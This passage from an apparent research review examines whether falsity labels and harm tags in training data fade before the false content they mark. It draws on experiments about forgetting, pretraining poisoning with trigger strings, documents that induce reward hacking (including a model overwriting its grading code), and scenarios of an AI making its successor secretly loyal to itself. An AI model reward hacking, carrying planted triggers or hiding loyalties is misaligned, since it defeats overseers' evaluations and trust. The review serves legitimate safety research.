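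Thelwall suggests that the models usually forget the retraction, or store it in a way that doesn't connect it to the paper's title and abstract. But the question told the models to answer from the title and abstract, which may have lowered the scores. Many of the negative answers said that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models relied on the prompt rather than on what they learned in training. A question that gave only the title and asked what had happened to the paper might test recall better.

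In studies of commercial chatbots, the chatbots have noted retractions more often, but these results are less informative about training because the chatbots may search the web. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on 93 retracted stem cell papers by asking which study had reached a given conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction for about half of the 93. Grok 3 did so for 32, while DeepSeek mentioned no retractions and invented most of its references.

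In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers, while three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Depending on the tool, overviews of the papers' subjects included between two and eight of the papers without a warning.

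These results don't show that retraction labels faded, because nobody tested the models on the retractions soon after they trained on the notices. The labels also differ from those in the disclaimer experiments, where every document carried a warning. A retraction notice is usually a separate text, and many copies and summaries of a retracted paper don't mention it, so a model may have trained on the finding far more often without its label than with it.

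Open training data would make this easier to check. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, answering confidently based on invalidated research. The institute publishes its training data, so a researcher could count how often a retracted finding appears with and without its retraction notice, and test saved versions of the model from before and after it trained on those documents.

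## What determines how fast a model forgets what it learned?

Some falsity labels work at the end of training. In Slocum and colleagues' chats, a system prompt telling the model to pretend stopped it from believing any of the false claims. Whether such a label fades faster than the content depends on what makes a model forget.

A model forgets only when someone trains it further, because its weights don't change in storage. Many training runs use weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually erases older updates. But the models in *Octen-WebGR* forgot earlier material even though they were trained without weight decay. That leaves interference, in which later updates change the same weights for other purposes.

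### How one fact disturbs another

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains interference with a simplified picture of a model's memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key vector $k$, and each possible answer, such as Italy, has a vector $u$. A matrix $W$ connects the two. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

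One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds this to the matrix:

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The step is meant to change only what the model answers about $x_j$. But every subject shares the same matrix, so the score of answer $y$ for an older subject $x_h$ changes too, by

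$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

The first part shows which answers the step promotes. The second, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys, and it determines which old facts the step affects. If a model learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it becomes a little more likely to put Milan in Greece too, because the two names have similar keys. Learning that "Loc_fcfb46ee" is in Greece has almost no effect on where the model puts Milan.

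Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models between a thousand and a million invented locations. With a million city-like names, accuracy on real cities fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, although the models learned those facts just as completely. The team also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with random ones. The figures below are for 10,000 new facts, and the similarity is the average cosine between the new keys and those of real cities, measured before any fine-tuning.

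| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Adding up the disturbance from many new facts gives their forgetting law, in which the chance that the model forgets the old fact depends on a single ratio:

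$$r_h = \frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j} \rho_{jh}^2.$$

The margin $m_h$ is the stored answer's lead in score over the runner-up before fine-tuning. $S_h$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact and each new one, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. A smaller ratio means a higher chance of forgetting, so a model is more likely to forget a fact if the learning rate is high, if the new facts are numerous or similar to it, or if its answer was only narrowly ahead. Four times as many new facts of the same kind would double the disturbance, because $S_h$ is under a square root.

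The law assumes that the keys stay fixed and that the disturbances add up to roughly Gaussian noise. Kaplan and colleagues present it as a guide to which facts a model will forget first, and it can't be used to predict how many steps the forgetting will take.

It also suggests that a lot of further training may be fairly harmless. In another of their experiments, a model was trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. Its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. Without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed stable. Later training on customer-service chats and code, as in the cake example, might therefore disturb the oven temperature less than the same number of steps on new recipes would. It would probably still cause some forgetting, since fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of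 instructions and answers, left factual accuracy 7.4 points below its peak.

### Measured forgetting curves

The cleanest forgetting curve comes from Banaei and colleagues, who inserted documents into one of two otherwise matching training runs and compared saved checkpoints. A single exposure to a document made its text more probable. Of the peak gain, 68% remained after 1,000–2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000–6,000, and 19% after 12,000–16,000. These figures are upper bounds because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after the document and so missed the true peak.

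The finished model hid this fading, as noted earlier, because early and late documents ended up with about equal effects. The numbers at the two ends explain why:

| When the model saw the document | Peak gain (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

The product of the values in each row is about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run, so early documents changed the model much more than late ones, but thousands of large updates then overwrote those changes. Late documents had a small effect that later training barely disturbed. These two differences nearly cancelled, but would not under a different learning-rate schedule.

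Comparing claims from early and late in training within one finished model has the same problem as a test of label durability. If labels had equal effects on both groups, that would not show that the labels had lasted.

Forgetting is fast at first and then slows. In the OLMo 2 run, the gain falls from 68% to 39% in about 3,500 updates and takes about 9,000 to halve again. Some of this slowing is probably due to the falling learning rate, and only documents from the first half of the run could contribute to the last figure. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found the same general pattern. In *FOREVER* (2026), where models learned one task after another, loss on the old tasks rose about seven times faster per step early on than later.

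None of these step counts carries over directly to the cake model. Each update in the OLMo 2 run covered about 2.1 million tokens, whereas a batch of eight cake documents has about 4,000. Banaei and colleagues also measured the effect of a single exposure, but a model usually sees a label many times. When they repeated research papers up to 32 times, the gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of repetitions, from 0.023 nats per token for one repetition to 0.73 for 32.

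### Repetition and variety

The evidence is mixed on whether models forget repetitive material faster. If they do, a model is likely to forget a generic warning with fixed wording sooner than the varied documents below it.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that a model forgets facts faster when it learns them from identical passages than from paraphrases. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, ten times each at intervals of 100 steps. Some passages were repeated word for word and others were paraphrased each time. The identical passages raised the probability of the facts more at first, but after 2,000 steps the two groups were at about the same level. By analogy, a warning with fixed wording would start out stronger than one with varied wording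 but lose that advantage.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Hedderich, 2026) offers a possible reason why models need to see heavily duplicated text so many times before they can recite it. In the Pythia models, the updates that helped a model memorise this text conflicted with the updates from other training data, and this conflict caused forgetting.

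O'Neill and colleagues got a different result when they taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the model trained on a single statement of each fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen in the repetitive version and 46% in the varied one. On a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

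So variety seems to reduce forgetting, but this comparison changed both how the model learned the early facts and how it learned the later ones. In a follow-up experiment, the team varied the two separately, with one early fact and ten later ones.

| How the model learned the original fact | Correct after ten repetitive facts | Correct after ten varied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
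| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Forgetting depended almost entirely on the later facts. The variety of the original fact's examples had no clear effect (estimated difference −2.4 points, uncertainty range −9.2 to 4.1). One likely reason the later facts mattered is that 24 steps on the same sentence push the weights further in one direction than 24 steps on different sentences, so repetitive training does more damage to what the model had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of the updates, so they can't separate this from an effect of variety itself.

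If this result holds for labels, a repetitive warning is no more easily forgotten than the varied documents below it, and developers should worry more about what the later training looks like. But even in the varied version, training on twenty facts cut the model's score on unrelated maths, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. That damage might hide differences that would appear with gentler training.

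### Lost access and lost knowledge

A model can stop giving an answer while most of what it learned remains in its weights. In O'Neill and colleagues' repetitive version, the models had often kept most of the probability gain for facts they could no longer answer questions about. About 69% of their wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, which came up in place of the old one.

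Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model retains when it seems to have forgotten. They pretrained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model, saved at various points, on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The copy from step 150 answered nearly all of these correctly, and the copy from the end of the second task answered 96%, which suggests that the model had retained most of what it learned from the biographies.

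Zheng and colleagues call the missing part task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps had undone most of it but left the knowledge in place. Safety training was similarly easy to undo and restore. Ten examples that taught Llama 2 7B Chat to be an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on refusals to ten harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%.

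A change of prompt can sometimes restore an ability that a model seems to have forgotten. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on a series of language tasks until they failed at the earlier ones. For instance, a model asked whether one sentence followed from another might answer "Health and Wellness", a category from a later task on sorting questions by topic. For each task, the team took 100 questions that the model used to get right and added a meaningless string of tokens to the instruction. With the right string, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

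That figure probably overstates how much the models had kept. An automated search chose each string because it made the correct answer, or the opening of a correct explanation, more probable. Many of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the search might sometimes extract the right one from a model that had not kept the relevant knowledge. The team's measurements of what the models relied on are better evidence. When a model wrote a wrong explanation, the instruction influenced its words less than when it wrote a correct one, and the difference was clearest in the early layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction no longer activated the right ability.

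This complicates the earlier test of putting the old marker on a new claim. The model might ignore the marker because it has become less responsive to instructions in general, even though it would still recognise the marker if asked. Also testing it with an unrelated instruction would help distinguish this from forgetting the marker.

Hidden knowledge can also make relearning faster. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on a behaviour, trained it away until they behaved roughly as they had at the start, and then trained it in again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all of them began relearning from about the same score. A model that has stopped recommending 450°F might start again after far fewer cake documents than it first needed.

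If a model loses access to the false content of a labelled document, users see a correct answer, at least for now, but if it loses access only to the label, they may see the false claim even though the warning is still somewhere in the weights.

### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later training undoes the effect of a small dataset much faster than that of a large one, which the paper calls elasticity. Developers pretrain a model on trillions of tokens, then use a tiny fraction of that amount to align it, or train it to behave as people want. A little more fine-tuning should therefore damage the alignment much more than what the model learned in pretraining.

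Their proof uses the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text high probability can also encode it in few bits, so they treat training as compressing several datasets at once with limited capacity. $\mathcal{D}_1$ is the large pretraining set, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the smaller alignment set, and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set that someone adds later. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as normalised compression rates, which measure how well the model fits the first two sets, the theorem states that

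$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|} \ll 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further.

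The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All text consists of just two tokens, 0 and 1, and a larger model can capture longer sequences of them.
- The datasets are independent of one another.
- The probabilities of different texts follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with the same parameters in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation.
- The model compresses all the datasets together, so the order in which it saw them has no effect.

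The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because the argument is about what happens when one dataset follows another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI at different stages of training, and base models changed most when the text came late, though the pattern was less clear after post-training. A small dataset can evidently have a large effect if it comes last.

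The theorem's sign also conflicts with how Ji and colleagues interpret it. They define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean shorter codes and a better fit, but they interpret the increase they prove as a worse fit. The theorem is therefore more reliable for comparing how fast the two fits change than for determining whether they get worse, so the direction of change has to come from experiments.

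In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The deterioration then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the faster deterioration by comparing the model to a spring, where more alignment pulls the model further from its pretrained state and so strengthens the force pulling it back.

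But here the later data taught the reverse of the earlier data, whereas further training on chats and code does not teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F. In a closer test, Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using four datasets, which ranged from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. At the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower datasets deteriorated faster.

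Their equations predict this. In the simplest version, the pull away from a trained behaviour includes the term

$$\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}_i^+)^2,$$

where $\pi^+$ is the probability that the model shows the behaviour and $\tilde{\pi}_i^+$ is the probability that its next word is token $i$ when it does. If it always uses the same token, the sum is 1. If it chooses evenly among ten, the sum is 0.1, so the pull is a tenth as strong.

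However, all the models had already trained on Alpaca before the safety training, so the later Alpaca stage may have partly returned them to an earlier state. Data that were new to the models would have been a cleaner test of forgetting.

### What this predicts for labels

None of these experiments included a falsity label, so the predictions below are inferences. They also point in different directions.

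Suppose a developer has 1,000 false claims, each of which appears in 40 documents of about 500 tokens. If every document about cakes starts with a 25-token warning about the oven temperature, the model sees about 20,000 tokens on that claim and 1,000 tokens of warning. Elasticity would then suggest that the warning's effect fades about twenty times faster than the claim's. This applies the theorem far outside its assumptions, because a claim and its warning are not independent datasets and one is not vastly larger than the other. Still, the direction agrees with Huang and colleagues' result if the warning always has the same wording. A claim-specific warning would fade first.

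The model sees a generic marker far more often than any one claim, since the marker appears on all 40,000 documents. If repetition strengthens the marker's effect, as it did for the OLMo 2 documents, the model should learn the marker's meaning much more firmly than it learns any one claim. A marker made of random characters might have a further advantage. Overlap is mutual, so if learning facts about random identifiers barely disturbs facts about Milan, learning ordinary facts later should barely disturb what the model knows about a random string. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this direction.

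But that protects only the marker's meaning. The model was trained on the link between the marker and cakes in just 40 documents, so a generic marker could keep working on new claims long after it had stopped protecting users from the old ones.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest another way labels could fade first. If a label makes the model answer more hesitantly or sceptically, it may behave like task alignment, which disappeared within 150 steps, while the false temperature would behave more like the biographies. This is most plausible when the later training teaches a new style of answering, for example through thousands of confident replies to customers.

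The forgetting law gives less support to the idea that the label and the content fade at different speeds. In that account, the overlap depends on the subject of a fact, and the label and the content have the same subject, so new documents about ovens should disturb both equally. The margin could still differ. If the label has made 350°F only slightly more likely than 450°F, the second most likely answer, a small disturbance is enough to reverse their order. The belief rate could then jump even though the label had lost little of its strength, which is another reason to measure the change in log-odds.

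Elasticity may reduce belief in false claims about well-known facts. If further training pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, it also pulls it back towards the correct answer of 350°F, with or without a label. This would not correct a false claim about an invented company, because the model learned nothing about the company in pretraining. A delayed rise in belief is therefore more likely for invented or recent claims than for ones that contradict common knowledge.

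Harm tags could be even easier to lose. Web text contains a lot of abuse, so the large pretraining set supports insults, and a return to the pretrained state would undo the tag and bring the insults back. For rare material, such as instructions for making a particular weapon, the pretraining data may contain almost nothing that supports either the tag or the text.

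## Does false content survive later training?

A falsity label can fade before the false content only if the content survives further training. Several teams have trained models on unlabeled false or undesirable text and then trained them further, mostly with post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Much of the content survived largely unrelated training, though often in weaker form. Training that contradicted the content weakened it far more, even in small amounts.

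### False comparisons from pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had altered. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and preference training, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. Comparison models went through the same stages without the altered text.

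In one set of models, the altered text asserted 50 false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and 50 arbitrary product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones. After post-training, these models still favoured the planted answers up to about 25 percentage points more often than the comparison models did, on questions whose wording was not in the training data. One 7-billion-parameter model output the claim that Texas was smaller than California, with a wrong area for Texas as support.

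The team also tried to plant three behaviours triggered by a particular string of text. After post-training, the string still made models produce gibberish in up to 100% of responses, and it still made models of most sizes repeat their prompts. The gibberish lasted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was altered. The third behaviour, complying with harmful requests, was absent after post-training, but the models had never learned to do it coherently, so its absence is not evidence that safety training made them forget it.

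These results show that a false belief can survive post-training, but not how much of it survives. Zhang and colleagues only looked at sample answers from the models before post-training, so there is no starting figure to compare with. The false content was also plentiful, at about a million tokens per comparison if the 100 comparisons shared the altered text equally. Because the altered text was scattered at random through pretraining, the models saw some of it shortly before post-training began.

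### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* gives figures for both points. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on generated documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then described similar situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. For example, a model designing its own successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

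Some models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of the documents, spread throughout pretraining. Others were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, either during midtraining (a shorter stage after the main pretraining) or in a brief extra stage after midtraining. All the models then had the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often they chose the bad action. The last column gives the share of the content effect that remained, using the earlier log-odds definition.

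| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training | Content effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Reversed |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 25% |
| Bad behaviour, extra stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | 21% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 77% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 40% |
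| Good behaviour, extra stage | 0.9% | 14.4% | 32% |

The effect of the documents about good behaviour lasted best when models saw them throughout pretraining. Those models also saw about ten times as many of these documents, so either the amount or the timing could be responsible.

The share of the effect that survives depends on the prompt. The figures above come from tests in which a system prompt told the post-trained model that it was an AI assistant, which is close to how the researchers questioned the base models. Without that prompt, the late documents about bad behaviour kept 37–44% of their effect and the late documents about good behaviour only 20–24%. Good behaviour therefore didn't consistently outlast bad, even though the post-training included safety examples.

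In the reversed result, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than models with no added documents. The researchers suggest that post-training can more easily target a behaviour that the model was exposed to early. However, the rate of bad choices had already dropped early in midtraining, while the model was still training on the same kind of documents, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that.

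The effect shrank more on less familiar questions. The researchers wrote a second set of questions from a textbook and generated no documents to match them. On these questions, the late documents about bad behaviour had raised the rate of bad choices from 40% to 60% or 68%. After post-training, the rates were 41% and 43%, compared with 39% without the documents. About 13% of the effect remained, and differences that small could easily be noise. Testing on questions close to the training documents may therefore make content look more durable than it is in wider use.

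OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The team trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. One version got the documents about good behaviour, one got those about bad behaviour, and one got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, but no safety training.

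The three versions still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than in *Alignment Pretraining*. The gap was even smaller on the textbook questions. The versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversations, and on average across tasks where the model acted as an agent. The version trained on bad behaviour did better on one benchmark of concern for human well-being.

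OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning post-training. That seems too strong for the multiple-choice questions, where a clear difference remained. On the realistic tests, the documents may never have had much effect, so post-training may have had little to remove. Both versions trained on the documents scored at least as well on every chat test as the version that wasn't. Training on documents about AI misbehaviour may have mattered more than whether the AI in them misbehaved.

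### Content that stops showing

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring. They trained base models on documents claiming either that Claude, Anthropic's model, always reward hacks or that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

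The documents had a modest effect at first. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents claiming that Claude always does it, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. In Haiku, a separate Claude model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Haiku also reasoned explicitly about maximising its reward in 4.5% of responses, up from 0.1%.

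The team then put copies of Haiku through several kinds of realistic post-training. Slight increases in reward hacking remained after all of them, though some may be due to chance. In most cases, the documents raised the rate of reasoning about reward by less than one percentage point after this training.

The most serious behaviour was overwriting the code that graded the model's work. After minimal training that rewarded only the format of answers, the model attempted this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. After realistic post-training, the rate was indistinguishable from zero. Behaviour this rare is hard to measure, so a small tendency may remain.

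Effects tended to last better through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which already reflect the documents, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on text from elsewhere. If so, the number of later training steps is a poor guide to how much content will survive, because the source of the later text also matters.

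In a further experiment, supervised fine-tuning left all the models with little reasoning about reward. The team then trained them on tasks that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those previously trained on documents saying that Claude always reward hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents evidently had a lasting effect that ordinary testing missed. This resembles the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found after training a behaviour away.

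### Later training on other subjects

Post-training may include safety examples that oppose the content, so it is an imperfect test of fading. *Alignment Pretraining* also includes a more neutral test. After post-training, the researchers trained their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and tested them along the way. The rate of bad choices generally stayed where it was at the end of post-training, whichever documents a model had seen.

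This counts against the elasticity argument, which predicts that further training will pull a model back towards its pretrained state. But the test was fairly mild, because it used less than a fifth as many tokens as the supervised fine-tuning before it, and the multiple-choice questions came from material the models had already seen in midtraining. The largest losses of content had also already happened. Forgetting usually slows over time, as the single-exposure curves from OLMo 2 showed, so stable retention late in training does not mean that the early losses were small.

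Unrelated text may weaken false content more when a model trains on both together. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five implanted claims, including one about baking cakes. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text, or using fewer false documents, weakened the traces that the claims left in the models' activations. These changes also affected how strongly the models believed the claims. The findings are about how firmly a model learns a claim, not how quickly it forgets one, but a weakly learned claim needs less further weakening before it disappears.

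### Later training that contradicts the content

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, compared neutral and contradictory training directly. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules that ignores cost. A second copy trained on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then went through general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples of voyages and the crews chosen for them.

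In the neutral version, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every example. Each model kept the motive from its documents. On test voyages where the motives conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. The replacements outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, but 2% understates the contradiction, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and only the replacements favoured one over the other.

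In conversation, the first model could still state the charter's rules, and it claimed to prefer them to profit about as often as before. It also followed them more often when doing so cost little extra. The contradictory examples had changed the model's actions but had little effect on what it could say. A model trained on the cake documents might likewise keep describing the 450°F claim long after it stopped using that temperature in recipes.

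Later training can also weaken content without openly contradicting it. In a second setting, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented version of Python with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then trained the models on programs that followed four of the rules and left out four others. As this training went on, the models used the first four rules more often and the other four less often. Programs that omit a rule may teach the model to write ordinary Python instead.

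The training method also mattered. In another model, the documents still raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised training on the neutral voyage examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The team ran most conditions only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

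The effects of content can sometimes survive later training. Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. But the documents about good behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining* did not reliably protect models against narrow harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all the models became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining documents.

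### True facts under repeated contradiction

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested the reverse order in *Layer of Truth*, with true content from pretraining and false statements in the later data. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, and varied how much of the text was false. For instance, some of the false text said that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

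When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When half was false and half true, they gave it only 27–33% of the time, probably because pretraining had already taught them the truth. When 90% or more was false, the rate passed 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models were mostly switching from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming unsure.

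The models' preferences stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a short one. This is another reason to track log-odds as well as the belief rate.

The false answers also carried over poorly to another language. When Churina and colleagues asked about the same facts in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

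Some of the change was probably general damage. The models became much worse at a test of commonsense reasoning, although the paper describes overall performance as intact, and after about 1,000 steps their explanations often broke down into repetition. Copying activations from an undamaged model into the altered models' later layers restored up to 57% of the lost answers. This locates the problem, but it doesn't show that the altered models had kept the true facts, because the correct activations came from the undamaged model.

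Churina and colleagues did not follow the false text with clean text, so their results cover how a false belief forms but not how long it lasts. In *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project for the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, Le-Cascarino implanted beliefs with synthetic documents, then trained the model to reverse them, and tracked its ability to tell the true version from the false one through both phases. The project had only 34 eligible questions, so it is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about rates. Deliberate reversal is also a different test from fading, since a claim that correction removes might have survived a long period of unrelated training.

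### Which false claims are likely to last

How long a false claim lasts thus depends heavily on whether later data address it. Customer-service chats and code never mention cakes, but a general collection of instructions and answers will contain recipes, most of which will use 350°F, so a developer who trains on it will correct the cake claim without meaning to. No ordinary dataset will correct an invented claim about an obscure company, so that claim should last much longer, provided the model saw it often enough to learn it well. A false claim that a model applies to new problems is more likely to fade than one it only repeats, because the documents' wider effects on AI behaviour faded first.

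## Does the effect of a label survive later training?

False content can persist through a good deal of later training. No published experiment seems to have followed both the content and its label through the same training run, so we have to infer from related experiments whether the label lasts as long.

Luo and colleagues measured two rates of forgetting in one model, and the gap between them depended on the learning rate $\eta$. Their small models stopped producing the deleted grammar rules after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and lost the ability to interpret them after a number proportional to $1/\eta^2$. We would expect this if a steady push caused the first change and random drift caused the second. After $t$ steps, a steady push has moved the weights by about $\eta t$, but random steps partly cancel and move them by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Cutting the learning rate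 to a tenth therefore delays the first change tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The team also saw a fast and a slow loss in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

If a label mainly changes what a model says, while the content is stored more deeply, gentle fine-tuning could remove the label's effect and leave the content almost unchanged. But the later text in this experiment consistently avoided the deleted rules, which trained the models to stop producing them. Customer-service chats and code wouldn't train a model to ignore a warning about cakes, so the warning's effect might fade as slowly as the content.

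### A harm tag followed by maths training

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a label lasts. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for harmfulness. In harmful passages, they inserted a special token, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at a random 5% of positions. Safe text never contained the token.

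The team then instruction-tuned the models on data that included refusals of harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They then sent the models harmful requests from standard safety benchmarks and measured how often the models complied.

A model trained on the tag from pretraining onward complied with about 8% of the requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and trained on it only during instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that a tag added late is brittle. This would fit the elasticity argument, in which behaviour learned from a large dataset is harder to undo. However, the two models differed in more than the timing of the tag.

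The team had also changed the rest of the pretraining data. In a separate comparison of these changes, all measured after the maths training, they made a large difference without any help from the tag:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
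| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

The 8% figure seems to belong to a model that had all of these data as well as the tag, while the 30% model started from ordinary pretraining. If so, the early tag reduced compliance from 20% to 8% (about 1.0 in log-odds), and the late tag reduced it from 38.8% to 30% (about 0.4). The early tag still looks stronger, but the data account for much of the gap between 8% and 30%.

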